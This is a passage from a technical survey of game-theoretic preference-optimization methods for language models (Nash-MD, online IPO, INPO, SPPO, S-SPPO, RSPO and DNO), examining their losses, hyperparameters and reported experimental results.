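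They then compared 14 models pairwise, once with the training judge and once with PaLM 2 Large as the evaluator. The table gives each policy's score, in percent, against RLHF and pure self-play. Only the training judge's scores include the KL terms of the regularized game.

| Policy | vs RLHF, judge | vs RLHF, PaLM 2 | vs self-play, judge | vs self-play, PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 74.1 | 48.9 | – | – |
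| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 76.9 | 59.8 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| β = 0.25 | 75.2 | 51.9 | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| β = 0.375 | 74.4 | 56.1 | 50.9 | 54.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 66.1 | 50.1 | 40.6 | 49.9 |
| β = 0.625 | 45.0 | 43.6 | 24.4 | 45.1 |
| β = 0.75 | 34.0 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 31.0 |
| Best response (β = 1) | 16.7 | 14.8 | 8.2 | 21.1 |
| Nash-EMA, 0.999, final weights | 64.0 | 46.8 | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| Nash-EMA, 0.9995, final weights | 53.1 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
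| Nash-EMA, 0.999, averaged weights | 61.7 | 47.7 | 36.3 | 46.4 |
| Nash-EMA, 0.9995, averaged weights | 67.1 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 48.8 |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, the policies with β from 0.125 to 0.375 did best, and the one with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others. The evidence for the whole range is weaker than for 0.125 alone, because the policy with β = 0.25 was level with both RLHF and self-play, given a margin of error of about 2.3 points. It also did worse than the settings on either side of it, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of β.

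The results for β are broadly similar under the judge and PaLM 2. Under both, β = 0.125 ranks first, results decline steeply above 0.5, and the best response ranks last among the game-trained policies. The comparison with RLHF differs. Nine of the 12 game-trained policies beat it under the judge, compared with five under PaLM 2, and only β = 0.125 and β = 0.375 did so by more than the margin of error.

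The KL terms may explain part of this. At τ = 0.008, an extra KL divergence of about 31 in the RLHF policy would account for the whole 25-point difference between self-play's two scores. The game-trained policies may also have learned to produce responses that this particular judge rates highly. Reporting the judge's raw win rate and the KL divergence separately would distinguish these explanations.

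Munos and colleagues suggest that the best-response policy did badly because of "preference hacking", meaning that it overfitted to the judge while learning to beat the starting model. Their figures don't fit that explanation well. An overfitted policy should score higher under the judge than under PaLM 2, but this one scored 93.3% against the starting model under the judge and 94.3% under PaLM 2. Its training was meant to maximize the score under the judge, yet every other trained policy scored higher on that measure. The optimization seems to have fallen short, probably because the starting model is too weak an opponent. Once the policy wins nearly every comparison, the judge's output is close to 1 for good and mediocre answers alike, which leaves little to learn from. This would also explain why results got worse as β rose.

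Munos and colleagues say their experiment does not show that Nash-MD is better than RLHF. The RLHF policy learned from a different model than the Nash-MD policy did, so the quality of the two models affects the comparison. They also used the same settings for all the game-based methods rather than tuning each one.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

A policy gradient learns directly from only one of the two answers it samples. Calandriello and colleagues reach the same equilibrium with a loss on both. They start from IPO (identity preference optimization), an earlier method for training on a fixed set of labeled pairs. For a winning answer y⁺ and a losing answer y⁻, its loss is

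( log [π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)] − log [π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

This loss trains the policy to favor the winner over the loser by 1/(2τ) more, in log-probability, than the starting model did. If y beats y′ 70% of the time, the target is 1/(2τ) in 70% of cases and −1/(2τ) in the rest, which averages to 0.2/τ. The squared loss penalizes overshooting the target, unlike the DPO loss, which always rewards a wider gap.

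Online IPO samples both answers from the current policy and uses the frozen judge to compare them, which turns IPO into a way of solving the game. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the loss is stationary only at the equilibrium of the regularized game, and that its average gradient points in the same direction as self-play's. Online DPO does not share this property in general. IPO-MD keeps the loss but samples both answers from the token-by-token blend, and in theory it settles at the same policy as Nash-MD-PG with the same τ and β.

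They compared the methods on summarization again, this time tuning each separately and running three seeds. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time, and IPO-MD beat it 60.8% of the time. Nash-MD-PG was level with online DPO. Blending made no measurable difference when training with the IPO loss, as online IPO scored 51.5% against IPO-MD, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The advantage of β = 0.125 over self-play in the earlier experiment may therefore be specific to the policy-gradient version or to its untuned settings.

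RLHF came last here, losing to Nash-MD-PG 73% to 27%, but the checkpoint selection favored the other methods. Calandriello and colleagues chose the RLHF checkpoint by its performance against the starting model after 10,000 steps. For every other method, they searched up to 30,000 steps for the checkpoint that did best against that RLHF policy.

In their experiments, the best τ was 1.0 for online IPO and IPO-MD but 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, although τ has the same meaning in all three methods' formulas. At a true equilibrium with τ = 1, no answer could be more than 2.7 times as likely as under the starting model. That change is far too small to explain online IPO's 79% win rate over RLHF if the starting model loses to RLHF almost every time, as it did in the earlier experiment. The trained policy is evidently not the equilibrium that its τ defines, so τ needs to be tuned separately for each method.

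### INPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, adapt the loss to training in a few large iterations. Their η is the inverse of the step size. With η as the step size, as elsewhere here, the INPO loss is

( log [π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)] − log [mₜ(y⁺ | x) / mₜ(y⁻ | x)] − η/2 )²

where mₜ is the same geometric blend as in Nash-MD. The policy must now improve on the blend rather than on the starting model alone. If ητ = 1, the blend is just the starting model and the formula becomes the IPO loss.

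INPO samples both answers from the current policy, so it never has to sample from the blend. The blend appears in the loss only as a ratio of two probabilities. The normalizing constant cancels in that ratio, so INPO can use the exact blend, which Nash-MD-PG has to approximate. INPO is a form of standard mirror descent, because its opponent is the current policy rather than the blend. Its loss requires only the winner of each pair, not an estimate of each answer's win rate.

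Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for three iterations, using a frozen pairwise judge of the same size. They sampled eight answers per prompt and found the best and worst with a knockout tournament, which takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to judge every pair. This saves computation but departs from the theory, in which both answers are random draws from the policy. Their settings correspond to a blend with one-third weight on the starting model. Setting τ to zero, which removes the starting model from the blend, lowered scores by about one point on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

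### Solving the game without training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) keeps the fixed judge but does not change the policy's weights. The method samples N answers to a prompt from the starting model, has the judge compare every pair, and computes an equilibrium over those N answers. One version computes it exactly by linear programming. The other uses mirror descent with a penalty for moving away from the previous step, not from the starting model. The system then draws its reply from the resulting distribution.

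The starting model still limits the result, because the method can only choose among answers that model produced. With 64 answers, the method also requires 2,016 comparisons for every new prompt, whereas Nash-MD makes its comparisons once, during training.

Hosseini and colleagues compared both inference-time versions with a Nash-MD-PG policy they trained from the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using the same judge. Counting draws as half a win, Qwen3-0.6B scored 34.2% against reference answers without further training, Nash-MD-PG scored 41.5%, and the two inference-time versions scored 50.5% and 52.0%. This is a weak test of Nash-MD-PG because the policy was trained for only one pass through the data, with β = 0.5, which is above the range that worked best for Munos and colleagues. With 100 test prompts, each score is also uncertain by six to eight points.

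Their check for cycles is more informative. In 73.8% of the 64-answer samples, one answer beat all the others under the judge, so the equilibrium was that answer. Picking the answer with the highest average win rate did almost as well as computing the equilibrium. On one dataset with a larger model, it scored 67.9%, compared with 68.8% for the equilibrium.

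## SPPO: fitting each answer's probability to its win rate

SPPO takes the exponential update of ordinary self-play and turns it into a regression, in which the policy learns to match a target number for each sampled answer. It uses neither Nash-MD's blend nor its penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### From the update to a loss

Taking logarithms of the exponential update gives

log [πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] = η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − log Z(x)

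The left side is the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the new policy makes an answer than the old one did, in natural-log units called nats. Z(x) is the update's rescaling constant. Even estimating it takes extra samples and extra calls to the judge, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2. They then minimize the squared error for each sampled answer:

loss = ( log [π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] − η · (P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − 1/2) )²

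An answer that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. Answers that win more often should gain probability, and those that win less often should lose it.

The value η/2 for log Z comes from assuming that a fair coin decides, for each pair of answers, which one always wins. As the number of answers grows, every answer's win rate then approaches 1/2, and Z approaches e^(η/2). If the judge instead ranks all the answers in a strict order, their win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z equals log((e^η − 1)/η). For η = 1 this is 0.54, close to the assumed 0.5. For η = 1000, the value used in the experiments, it is about 993, compared with the assumed 500.

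Wu and colleagues work out both cases and choose η/2 because intransitive human preferences partly motivated their method. Real judges are probably closer to the ordered case, since in most of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, one answer beat all the others, which would almost never happen if each comparison were a coin flip.

With the ordered constant, an answer that wins 80% of the time would have a target of −193, and only the top 0.7% of answers would gain probability. With such a large step, the exact update moves almost all the probability to the very best answers. SPPO's constant gives a milder rule that raises the probability of every answer with an above-average win rate.

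### One iteration in practice

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, ignoring the answers that come with it. They split the prompts into three parts and used one part per iteration, to limit overfitting. Each of the three iterations ran as follows:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current policy, at temperature 1.
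2. Compare the answers with PairRM, and average each answer's results against all five, counting the comparison with itself as a tie.
3. Keep the answers with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, and discard the other three.
4. Train on both with the SPPO loss, using η = 1000, a batch size of 64 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.
5. Pass the model from the end of the first epoch to the next iteration.

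Because each answer ties with itself, its estimated win rate always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and its target between −400 and 400.

The theory doesn't require step 3, since it averages over all of the policy's answers. Wu and colleagues kept two answers to compare SPPO fairly with iterative DPO, which trains on pairs. When they estimated the win rates from those two answers alone, the final LC win rate changed by only 0.3 points, so the method seems to work even with rough estimates.

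The learning-rate schedule is easy to copy wrongly. It covers 18 epochs, with warm-up over the first tenth, but only the model from the first epoch is carried forward. If the schedule ran as described, that model stopped training a little over halfway through the warm-up, at a learning rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. Shortening the schedule to one epoch while keeping the peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would nearly double the average learning rate.

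Wu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by the win rate on held-out prompts, as judged by PairRM. Because PairRM also supplied the training targets, this selection could favor settings that exploit its mistakes.

An implementation of SPPO is available in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. The example in verl's *Recipe* trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 20 epochs on MATH, a set of competition math problems, so its settings are a poor guide to reproducing the chat experiments.

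### A target the policy cannot reach

An answer with a win rate of 0.8 has a target of 1000 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 300 nats, which means the new policy should make it e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, times as likely. For many answers that is impossible, because a probability can't exceed one. If the old policy gave each token a probability of 50% on average, only an answer longer than about 430 tokens could gain 300 nats. One epoch at this learning rate changes an answer's log-probability by far less than that.

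The gradient of the loss shows what happens instead:

2 · (log-ratio − 300) · ∇ log π(y | x)

If the log-ratio rises from 0 to 10 during the epoch, the multiplier changes from −600 to −580. The squared error is almost a straight line over that range, so the loss pushes each answer's probability up or down with a nearly constant weight. The answer with a win rate of 0.8 is pushed up with weight 300, one with 0.6 is pushed up with weight 100, and one with 0.3 is pushed down with weight 200.

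As a result, η has little effect on how far the policy moves. Doubling η doubles the gradients, but optimizers such as Adam rescale them, which cancels most of the difference. The learning rate and the number of updates matter more. The KL penalty implied by the exponential update has a weight of 1/η = 0.001, so it hardly restrains the policy. An answer with a win rate of 0.8 whose log-probability rises by 10 nats has moved as if η were about 33 instead of 1000.

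The convergence theorem for SPPO uses a very different step size, proportional to 1/√T for T iterations, and its bound is useful only when η is small. With η = 1000, the minimum win rate that the proof's inequality guarantees for the average policy against its best opponent is no higher than 0.05%. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for a run at these settings, even if the policy could reach its targets.

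### What the pairwise losses constrain

Wu and colleagues compare SPPO with DPO and IPO by writing all three as losses on one pair, with a judge that is certain which answer wins. Let a be the winner's log-ratio divided by η, and b the loser's. Then

- DPO: −log σ(a − b)
- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

DPO and IPO depend only on the gap a − b. They can't distinguish a policy that raised the winner from one that lowered both answers and lowered the loser more. The following three outcomes have the same gap:

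| Outcome | a | b | DPO loss | IPO loss | SPPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner up, loser down | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner unchanged, loser down | 0 | −1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both down | −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 0 | 4.5 |

The SPPO loss equals ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)². The first term is half the IPO loss. The difference comes from the second term, which adds a penalty when the two log-ratios don't sum to zero.

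Wu and colleagues say that a main advantage of SPPO is that it raises the chosen answer's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. They cite Pal and colleagues, who observed in 2024 that DPO lowers the rejected answer's likelihood but barely changes the chosen one's. The problem is worst when there is only one pair per prompt, because no other comparison constrains the chosen answer's probability. If both answers lose probability, the policy may shift toward text that the judge never evaluated.

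At η = 1000, however, the extra penalty is very weak. At the start of an iteration, a and b are both zero, and all three losses push the winner up and the loser down equally hard. Suppose the winner then falls by 10 nats and the loser by 20. Since a and b are divided by 1000, they are only −0.01 and −0.02. SPPO then pushes the winner up 2% harder and the loser down 4% less hard than at the start. The winner can fall because the two answers share many words and all of the model's weights, and this small change in the push may not be enough to reverse the fall.

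The more noticeable difference in practice is that SPPO weights each update by the estimated win rate. A narrow win produces a small update, while DPO and IPO with hard labels initially treat it like a decisive win. Logging the two log-ratios separately shows whether winning answers are gaining probability.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, make a related criticism of DNO and INPO, arguing that matching the gap between two answers is necessary for the exponential update but not sufficient. This is true if the gaps are matched only for a limited set of pairs. If they are right for every possible pair, the policy must be the exact update, because the probabilities have to sum to one. SPPO instead sets a target for every answer, so if the constant η/2 is wrong, no probability distribution can meet all the targets at once.

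### Policy gradients and REBEL

The SPPO loss can also be read as a form of reinforcement learning. Minimizing it moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(y | x) · [ P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − 1/2 − (1/η) · log( π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x) ) ]

multiplied by 2η. This is the Nash-MD-PG update with three substitutions: the previous policy serves as both opponent and reference, and 1/η takes the place of τ. The win rate is the reward. SPPO thus needs neither the clipping that PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, applies to its updates, nor a second network to estimate values.

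This reading also lets Wu and colleagues justify the 1/2, which reduces noise without changing the average update, as in Nash-MD-PG. The ideal constant is (1/η) · log Z, but a rough approximation is enough.

That defense holds only if the answers are random draws from the policy in training. SPPO departs from this in two ways, so the choice of 1/2 matters more than the defense suggests. It samples at the start of an iteration and then makes about 300 updates on the same answers, so the later updates use samples from an outdated policy. It also keeps only the best and worst answers, and for those the constant affects the average update. No estimated win rate can exceed 0.9, so a constant of 0.993, the value for strictly ordered answers, would have pushed down the probability of both answers in every pair.

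REBEL, which Gao and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the constant altogether. It fits the difference between two answers' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. With win rates as the rewards, the loss is

( log [π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] − log [π(y′ | x) / πₜ(y′ | x)] − η · [P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ | x)] )²

For win rates of 0.8 and 0.3, REBEL's target is a gap of 500 nats between the two answers, while SPPO's targets are +300 for the first and −200 for the second, which give the same gap. REBEL needs no assumption about Z, but like DPO and IPO, it doesn't specify whether each answer's probability should rise or fall.

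*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives SPPO from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert while a second player looks for differences between them. In this derivation, the judge's win rates replace the expert, and the second player is subject to a χ² penalty, which grows with the square of the deviation. This gives another reason for SPPO's squared error but doesn't change the algorithm.

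### S-SPPO: discounting wins between similar answers

SPPO trains on the win rate itself, so an overconfident preference model makes its updates too large. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PairRM often gives a large advantage to one of two answers that mean nearly the same thing. The policy then learns to exaggerate a difference that may be noise.

Their remedy is to measure how similar the two kept answers are and shrink both win rates toward 1/2:

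calibrated win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (win rate − 1/2)

S is the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, with negative values set to zero. A separate encoder with 22.7 million parameters computes the embeddings. If the winner's win rate is 0.8 and S is 0.9, the calibrated win rate is 0.53 and the target falls from 300 nats to 30.

The adjustment can weaken a push but never reverse it, which limits the damage when the encoder misses an important difference, such as a minus sign that makes one of two otherwise identical solutions wrong. The adjustment would still remove most of the signal from such pairs, so Chen and colleagues limit their main claims to general chat.

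They also prove that the calibrated game is still constant-sum, because S is the same whichever answer comes first. The proof shrinks each comparison by the similarity of the two answers being compared. The algorithm instead averages a win rate over five answers and shrinks it by the similarity of a single pair, so the result only approximates a win rate in the calibrated game. The calibrated game can also have a different equilibrium from the judge's, although an answer that beats all others will normally still do so.

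The second change is a term that pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart:

λ · h(y⁺)ᵀ h(y⁻)

where h is the model's final hidden state, scaled to length one. Chen and colleagues added it because they worried that weaker targets would leave the policy unable to tell similar answers apart. With λ = 1, the term lies between −1 and 1, whereas a target of 300 starts with a squared error of 90,000. It is hard to see how such a small term could matter much, unless its effect builds up while the larger pushes cancel out across prompts.

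In Chen and colleagues' ablation, calibrating the win rates accounted for about half of the 2.7-point gain in LC win rate, and adding the second term accounted for the rest. Part of the gain may come from checkpoint selection, because they selected their checkpoints by PairRM's win rate, while the baseline, SPPO's released model, came from the first epoch. An iteration took about 66 minutes on eight H100 GPUs with or without the changes, so the extra computation is small.

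### RSPO: a penalty for leaving the starting model

SPPO compares each new policy only with the previous one. Three modest steps can therefore add up to a large move away from the starting model, into answers on which PairRM is less reliable. When Tang and colleagues continued SPPO for nine iterations, its LC win rate peaked at the third and later declined. Their method, RSPO, adds a penalty for distance from the starting model π_ref:

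RSPO loss = SPPO loss + λ · R(π, π_ref)

Nash-MD penalizes the same distance, and Tang and colleagues show that its practical version is a special case of their framework. RSPO needs no samples from a blend, however, and R doesn't have to be the usual KL divergence. They tested three main penalties, estimating each from the policy's own answers:

| Penalty | Quantity averaged over sampled answers | λ for Mistral-7B | Effect of a larger λ |
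| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref) | (log π − log π_ref)² | 0.5 | Longer answers, higher raw win rate |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | π_ref / π | 0.1 | Shorter answers, lower raw win rate |
| χ² | π / π_ref | 0.1 | Longer answers |

These quantities differ from the divergences, but their gradients point in the same direction. Reverse KL, the penalty used in RLHF, mainly discourages answers that the starting model would rarely give. Forward KL mainly discourages the policy from dropping answers that the starting model gives often. The two ratios can become very large for long texts, so Tang and colleagues clip their gradients at 10.

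A mix of forward and reverse KL worked best on Mistral-7B, raising the LC win rate from SPPO's 28.5% to 35.4%. Reverse KL alone worked best on the Llama and Gemma models. The convergence proof covers reverse KL and the mix, but not forward KL alone. It assumes that the training answers are fresh draws from the policy. Tang and colleagues justify this by describing a single optimizer update per iteration, though an epoch takes about 300 updates with SPPO's batch size.

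It isn't clear that the penalty works by keeping the policy close to the starting model. In the first iteration, a reverse KL penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the target for a win rate of 0.8 from 300 nats to 200, which is still out of reach. After a gain of 10 nats, the penalty's pull is less than 2% as strong as the push it opposes. These figures assume η = 1000, since Tang and colleagues kept SPPO's default settings.

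It is also puzzling that a larger reverse KL penalty made answers longer. The penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model, which writes shorter answers than the trained policies, so a larger one should have shortened them. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher win rates to reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few likely answers. Another possible reason is tuning, since they chose the penalty and λ separately for each base model but ran SPPO with its defaults. Measuring each policy's KL divergence from the starting model would show whether the penalty reduced drift.

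## Direct Nash Optimization and its practical version

DNO aims at the same exponential update as SPPO but trains on pairs of answers, which removes the rescaling constant Z(x). Rosset and colleagues derived a loss from this idea and analyzed the resulting algorithm, but they trained their models with DNO-Prct, a practical version that uses the simpler DPO loss.

### The loss as derived

In DNO, an answer's reward is its win rate against the current policy. Solving the exponential update for that win rate gives

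P(y ≻ πₜ | x) = (1/η) · log [πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] + (1/η) · log Z(x)

For any other policy π in place of πₜ₊₁, the right side gives the rewards that π implies, meaning the win rates for which π would be the exact update. Training adjusts π until its implied rewards match the real ones. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two answers y₁ and y₂:

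d = (1/η) · ( log [π(y₁ | x) / πₜ(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₂ | x) / πₜ(y₂ | x)] )

z = σ( P(y₁ ≻ πₜ | x) − P(y₂ ≻ πₜ | x) )

loss = −z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d)

Here π is the policy in training, πₜ is a frozen copy from the start of the iteration, and η is the step size. The implied difference in reward between the two answers is d, and z is σ applied to the true difference in their win rates. The loss is the cross-entropy between z and the prediction σ(d). Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − z, so training raises d while σ(d) is below z and stops when d equals the true difference in win rates. The factor 1/η corresponds to β in the DPO loss.

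This loss uses σ but doesn't assume Bradley-Terry preferences, because z is not the probability that y₁ beats y₂. In the earlier three-answer cycle, with policy probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, y2 beats y3 two times in three. But y3 has the higher win rate against the policy, 0.57 to 0.43, because it beats y1, the policy's most common answer. The target for y2 over y3 is therefore σ(−0.13) = 0.47, so training slightly favors y3, whereas training on the direct comparison alone would favor y2.

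In principle, the answer pairs can come from any source. A policy gradient needs fresh samples from the policy in training, but DNO fits a function to known targets, which don't depend on where the answers came from. Rosset and colleagues point out that the source still affects how much data the fit needs, and recommend sampling mostly from the current policy. They also include answers from a stronger model.

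### The procedure that was run

DNO-Prct starts from a fine-tuned model, in this case Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral-7B. Rosset and colleagues split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts of about 20,000 and used one part per iteration:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current policy, at temperature 0.7 and with top-p 0.95, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens.
2. Add GPT-4-Turbo's gold response.
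3. Have GPT-4-Turbo score all six candidates on the rubric described earlier. A separate check for repeated phrases automatically marks degenerate answers as negatives.
4. Treat every candidate that scored 5 or 6 as a positive, and pair it with each candidate that scored at least 2 points lower. If the positive came from the policy, a lead of 1 point is enough.
5. Mix in old pairs, at most 30% of those from the previous iteration, 15% of those from the one before, and so on.
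6. Train for at most one epoch with the DPO loss, using the current policy πₜ as the reference.

Most runs used a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a β of 0.1 or 0.05. Later iterations needed a lower learning rate. Tsai and colleagues tried 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ in their re-implementation and found that the choice changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, so the learning rate should be the first setting tested in a new run.

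Rosset and colleagues relaxed the margin in step 4 because gold responses rarely scored below 5. Policy answers can score at most 6, so they could rarely beat a gold response under a two-point rule. But the relaxed margin also applies when both answers come from the policy. Tsai and colleagues limit it to policy answers that beat the gold response, which changes the number of pairs considerably.

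Step 5 includes old pairs to stop the policy from returning to behaviors that earlier iterations trained away. The three iterations produced about 61,000, 103,000 and 50,000 new pairs. If the percentages refer to these numbers, the third iteration could add up to 40,000 old pairs, or 44% of its training set. The derived loss would require new win rates for the old pairs, measured against the current policy, but DNO-Prct reuses the old verdicts.

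### One prompt, worked through

Suppose the policy's five answers, A to E, score 6, 5, 4, 4 and 2, and the gold response scores 5. The positives are A, B and the gold response. The table lists the resulting pairs and the targets that the derived loss would use. Each candidate's win rate is estimated by comparing it with the policy's five answers, counting a higher score as a certain win and a tie as half a win. The estimated win rates are 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and the gold response, 0.4 for C and D, and 0.1 for E.

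| Positive | Negative | Score gap | Win-rate gap | Target z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| A | Gold | 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| A | C and D (two pairs) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A | E | 4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| B | C and D (two pairs) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| B | E | 3 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Gold | E | 3 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The rule selects nine pairs. A two-point margin without the exception would select five, and the narrower exception used by Tsai and colleagues would select six.

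B and the gold response have the same score, but only B forms pairs with C and D. At the first update, π equals πₜ and d is zero, so every pair has the same weight. The net push on each answer is then its number of wins minus its number of losses, which is +5 for A, +2 for B, 0 for the gold response, −2 each for C and D, and −3 for E. The exception therefore raises B but does not raise the equally good gold response.

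The threshold of 5 also removes whole prompts. If the best candidate scores 4, the prompt produces no pairs, so the policy learns nothing from its hardest prompts unless the gold response is good enough. The game has no such threshold, and the exact update would still favor a response that scores 4 over one that scores 2.

### A target that cannot reach one

Every target in the table is well below 1. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1, and z can't exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The DNO loss reduces to the DPO loss, −log σ(d), when z equals 1.

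For A and C, the true target is 0.62. With β = 0.1 (η = 10), the derived loss starts with a push of 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 and stops once A has gained 5 nats on C. The DPO loss starts with a push of 0.50, about four times as strong. At 5 nats its push is still 0.38, and no finite gap would bring it to zero, so it continues until the epoch ends.

Rosset and colleagues respond by multiplying all win rates by a constant c and dividing η by c. This leaves the exponential update unchanged, because it depends only on the product of the win rates and η, but it changes the target to σ(c × win-rate gap). With c = 10, a gap of 0.5 has a target of σ(5) ≈ 0.993, which is close enough to 1 for the DPO loss to be a good approximation.

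A large c makes large gaps harder to tell apart, because σ is nearly flat where its output is close to 1. With c = 10, gaps of 0.5 and 0.7 have targets of 0.993 and 0.999, so learning the difference between them takes much more data. In the proof of the error bound, a factor of 1/(1 − σ(1)), or about 3.7, would become 1/(1 − σ(10)), or about 22,000. The margin filter is meant to keep c small by discarding narrow wins. A gap of 0.2 needs c = 25 to reach a target of 0.993, while a gap of 0.5 needs only c = 10.

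This argument justifies the DPO loss after the fact, without changing the code. A run with β = 0.1 could represent η = 10 with c = 1, or η = 100 with c = 10. In the second case, A should gain 50 nats on C instead of 5. Rosset and colleagues expected the rescaling to require a larger β, but their values of 0.05 and 0.1 suggest a large c only if the intended step is also very large. As with SPPO, the learning rate and the number of updates probably determine how far the policy moves. Tsai and colleagues also used β = 0.1, and they say a sweep over β at a fixed margin would test the argument.

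### Why a score gap is only a proxy

The rescaling argument requires pairs with a large gap in win rate, but the filter selects pairs with a large gap in rubric score. An answer's win rate depends on the policy's other answers. Suppose two of five answers score 6 and 4. If the other three all score 5, the win rates are 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8. If the other three all score 2, the win rates are 0.9 and 0.7, a gap of only 0.2. The filter accepts the pair in both cases.

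These figures also assume that the higher score always wins, which isn't true of language-model judges. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases in which a judge scores one answer lower but prefers it in a direct comparison. Tsai and colleagues add that the rubric is ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as the step from 2 to 3. They also say they haven't measured how well the approximation holds. In their sweep, margins from 1 to 5 changed the LC win rate by at most 2.4 points. This is weak evidence about the theory, because the number of pairs fell from about 149,000 to 1,800 over the same range.

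Rating errors can also create a gap where there is none. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in most of their runs, and it sometimes returned fewer scores than there were candidates or numbered them inconsistently. They discarded incomplete replies. They always put the gold response last, so any position bias affected it in every prompt.

A developer with a cheap pairwise judge could avoid the proxy. Comparing the answers in pairs gives an estimated win rate for each, and z can be computed directly from these rates. The derived loss is then a weighted sum of two DPO losses, one for each order of the pair. Rosset and colleagues considered accurate win rates unrealistic to obtain, but rough estimates may be good enough, since SPPO lost only 0.3 points with estimates from two answers.

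INPO's squared loss needs no win-rate estimates, but the proof by Zhang and colleagues requires pairs drawn at random from the current policy, so using this loss wouldn't fix the problem with DNO-Prct's filtered pairs. In image generation, *Towards General Preference Alignment* makes a compromise closer to DNO-Prct's. It derives the same kind of target but finds it too hard to compute, so it uses a loss that only pushes the preference in the right direction.

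### Is it just iterative DPO?

Wu and colleagues object that the practical version uses the DPO loss in an existing iterative-DPO framework instead of the loss that Rosset and colleagues derived, which raises the question of whether it solves a game. They also point out that it relies on GPT-4 for both gold responses and scores, whereas SPPO needs only a small preference model. This reliance raises the question of where the practical version's gains come from.

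Rosset and colleagues agree that DNO-Prct is a form of iterative DPO and say the similarity is deliberate. They argue that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the equilibrium of any general preference. They consider the DNO framework broader than DPO. For instance, it can use Nash-MD's blend instead of the previous policy, although they did not run that version.

Their reply has good mathematical support. If training used every pair of answers, the net push on each answer at the first update would be proportional to its win rate minus 1/2, exactly as in SPPO. More generally, suppose the pairs are drawn at random from the current policy and the judge compares each pair once. Fitting the DPO loss to them then amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which, as shown earlier, ranks answers by their win rate against that policy. A policy that gives every answer some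 probability stays unchanged only when every answer wins exactly half the time against it, which makes it an equilibrium.

Training may never reach an equilibrium, even though it would stay at one once there. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study training in which each round's policy supplies the next round's answers and reference. Their main analysis uses IPO, whose exact solution in this setting is the exponential update, and they find similar behavior for DPO. With large steps and mostly on-policy sampling, the policy can oscillate indefinitely when preferences are cyclic. When preferences follow a consistent order, it can collapse onto a few answers. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence. DNO-Prct takes most of its answers from the current policy and resets the reference every iteration, so it is exposed to both risks, though three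 iterations may be too few to reveal an oscillation.

A policy that collapses to a single answer may still have reached equilibrium, because the equilibrium may itself be a single answer. Since the rubric yields only rankings, the equilibrium is the top-scoring answer, which ordinary reward maximization would also favor. This weakens the case for calling the experiment a test of general preferences. Rosset and colleagues reported benchmark scores but did not measure how close the policy came to equilibrium.

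On the role of the teacher, the composition of the training data supports both sides. These are the new pairs from the main run:

| Iteration | Gold beats policy | Policy beats gold | Policy beats policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30,700 (50%) | 4,200 (7%) | 25,900 (43%) |
| 2 | 20,300 (20%) | 19,400 (19%) | 62,900 (61%) |
| 3 | 7,100 (14%) | 32,400 (64%) | 10,900 (22%) |

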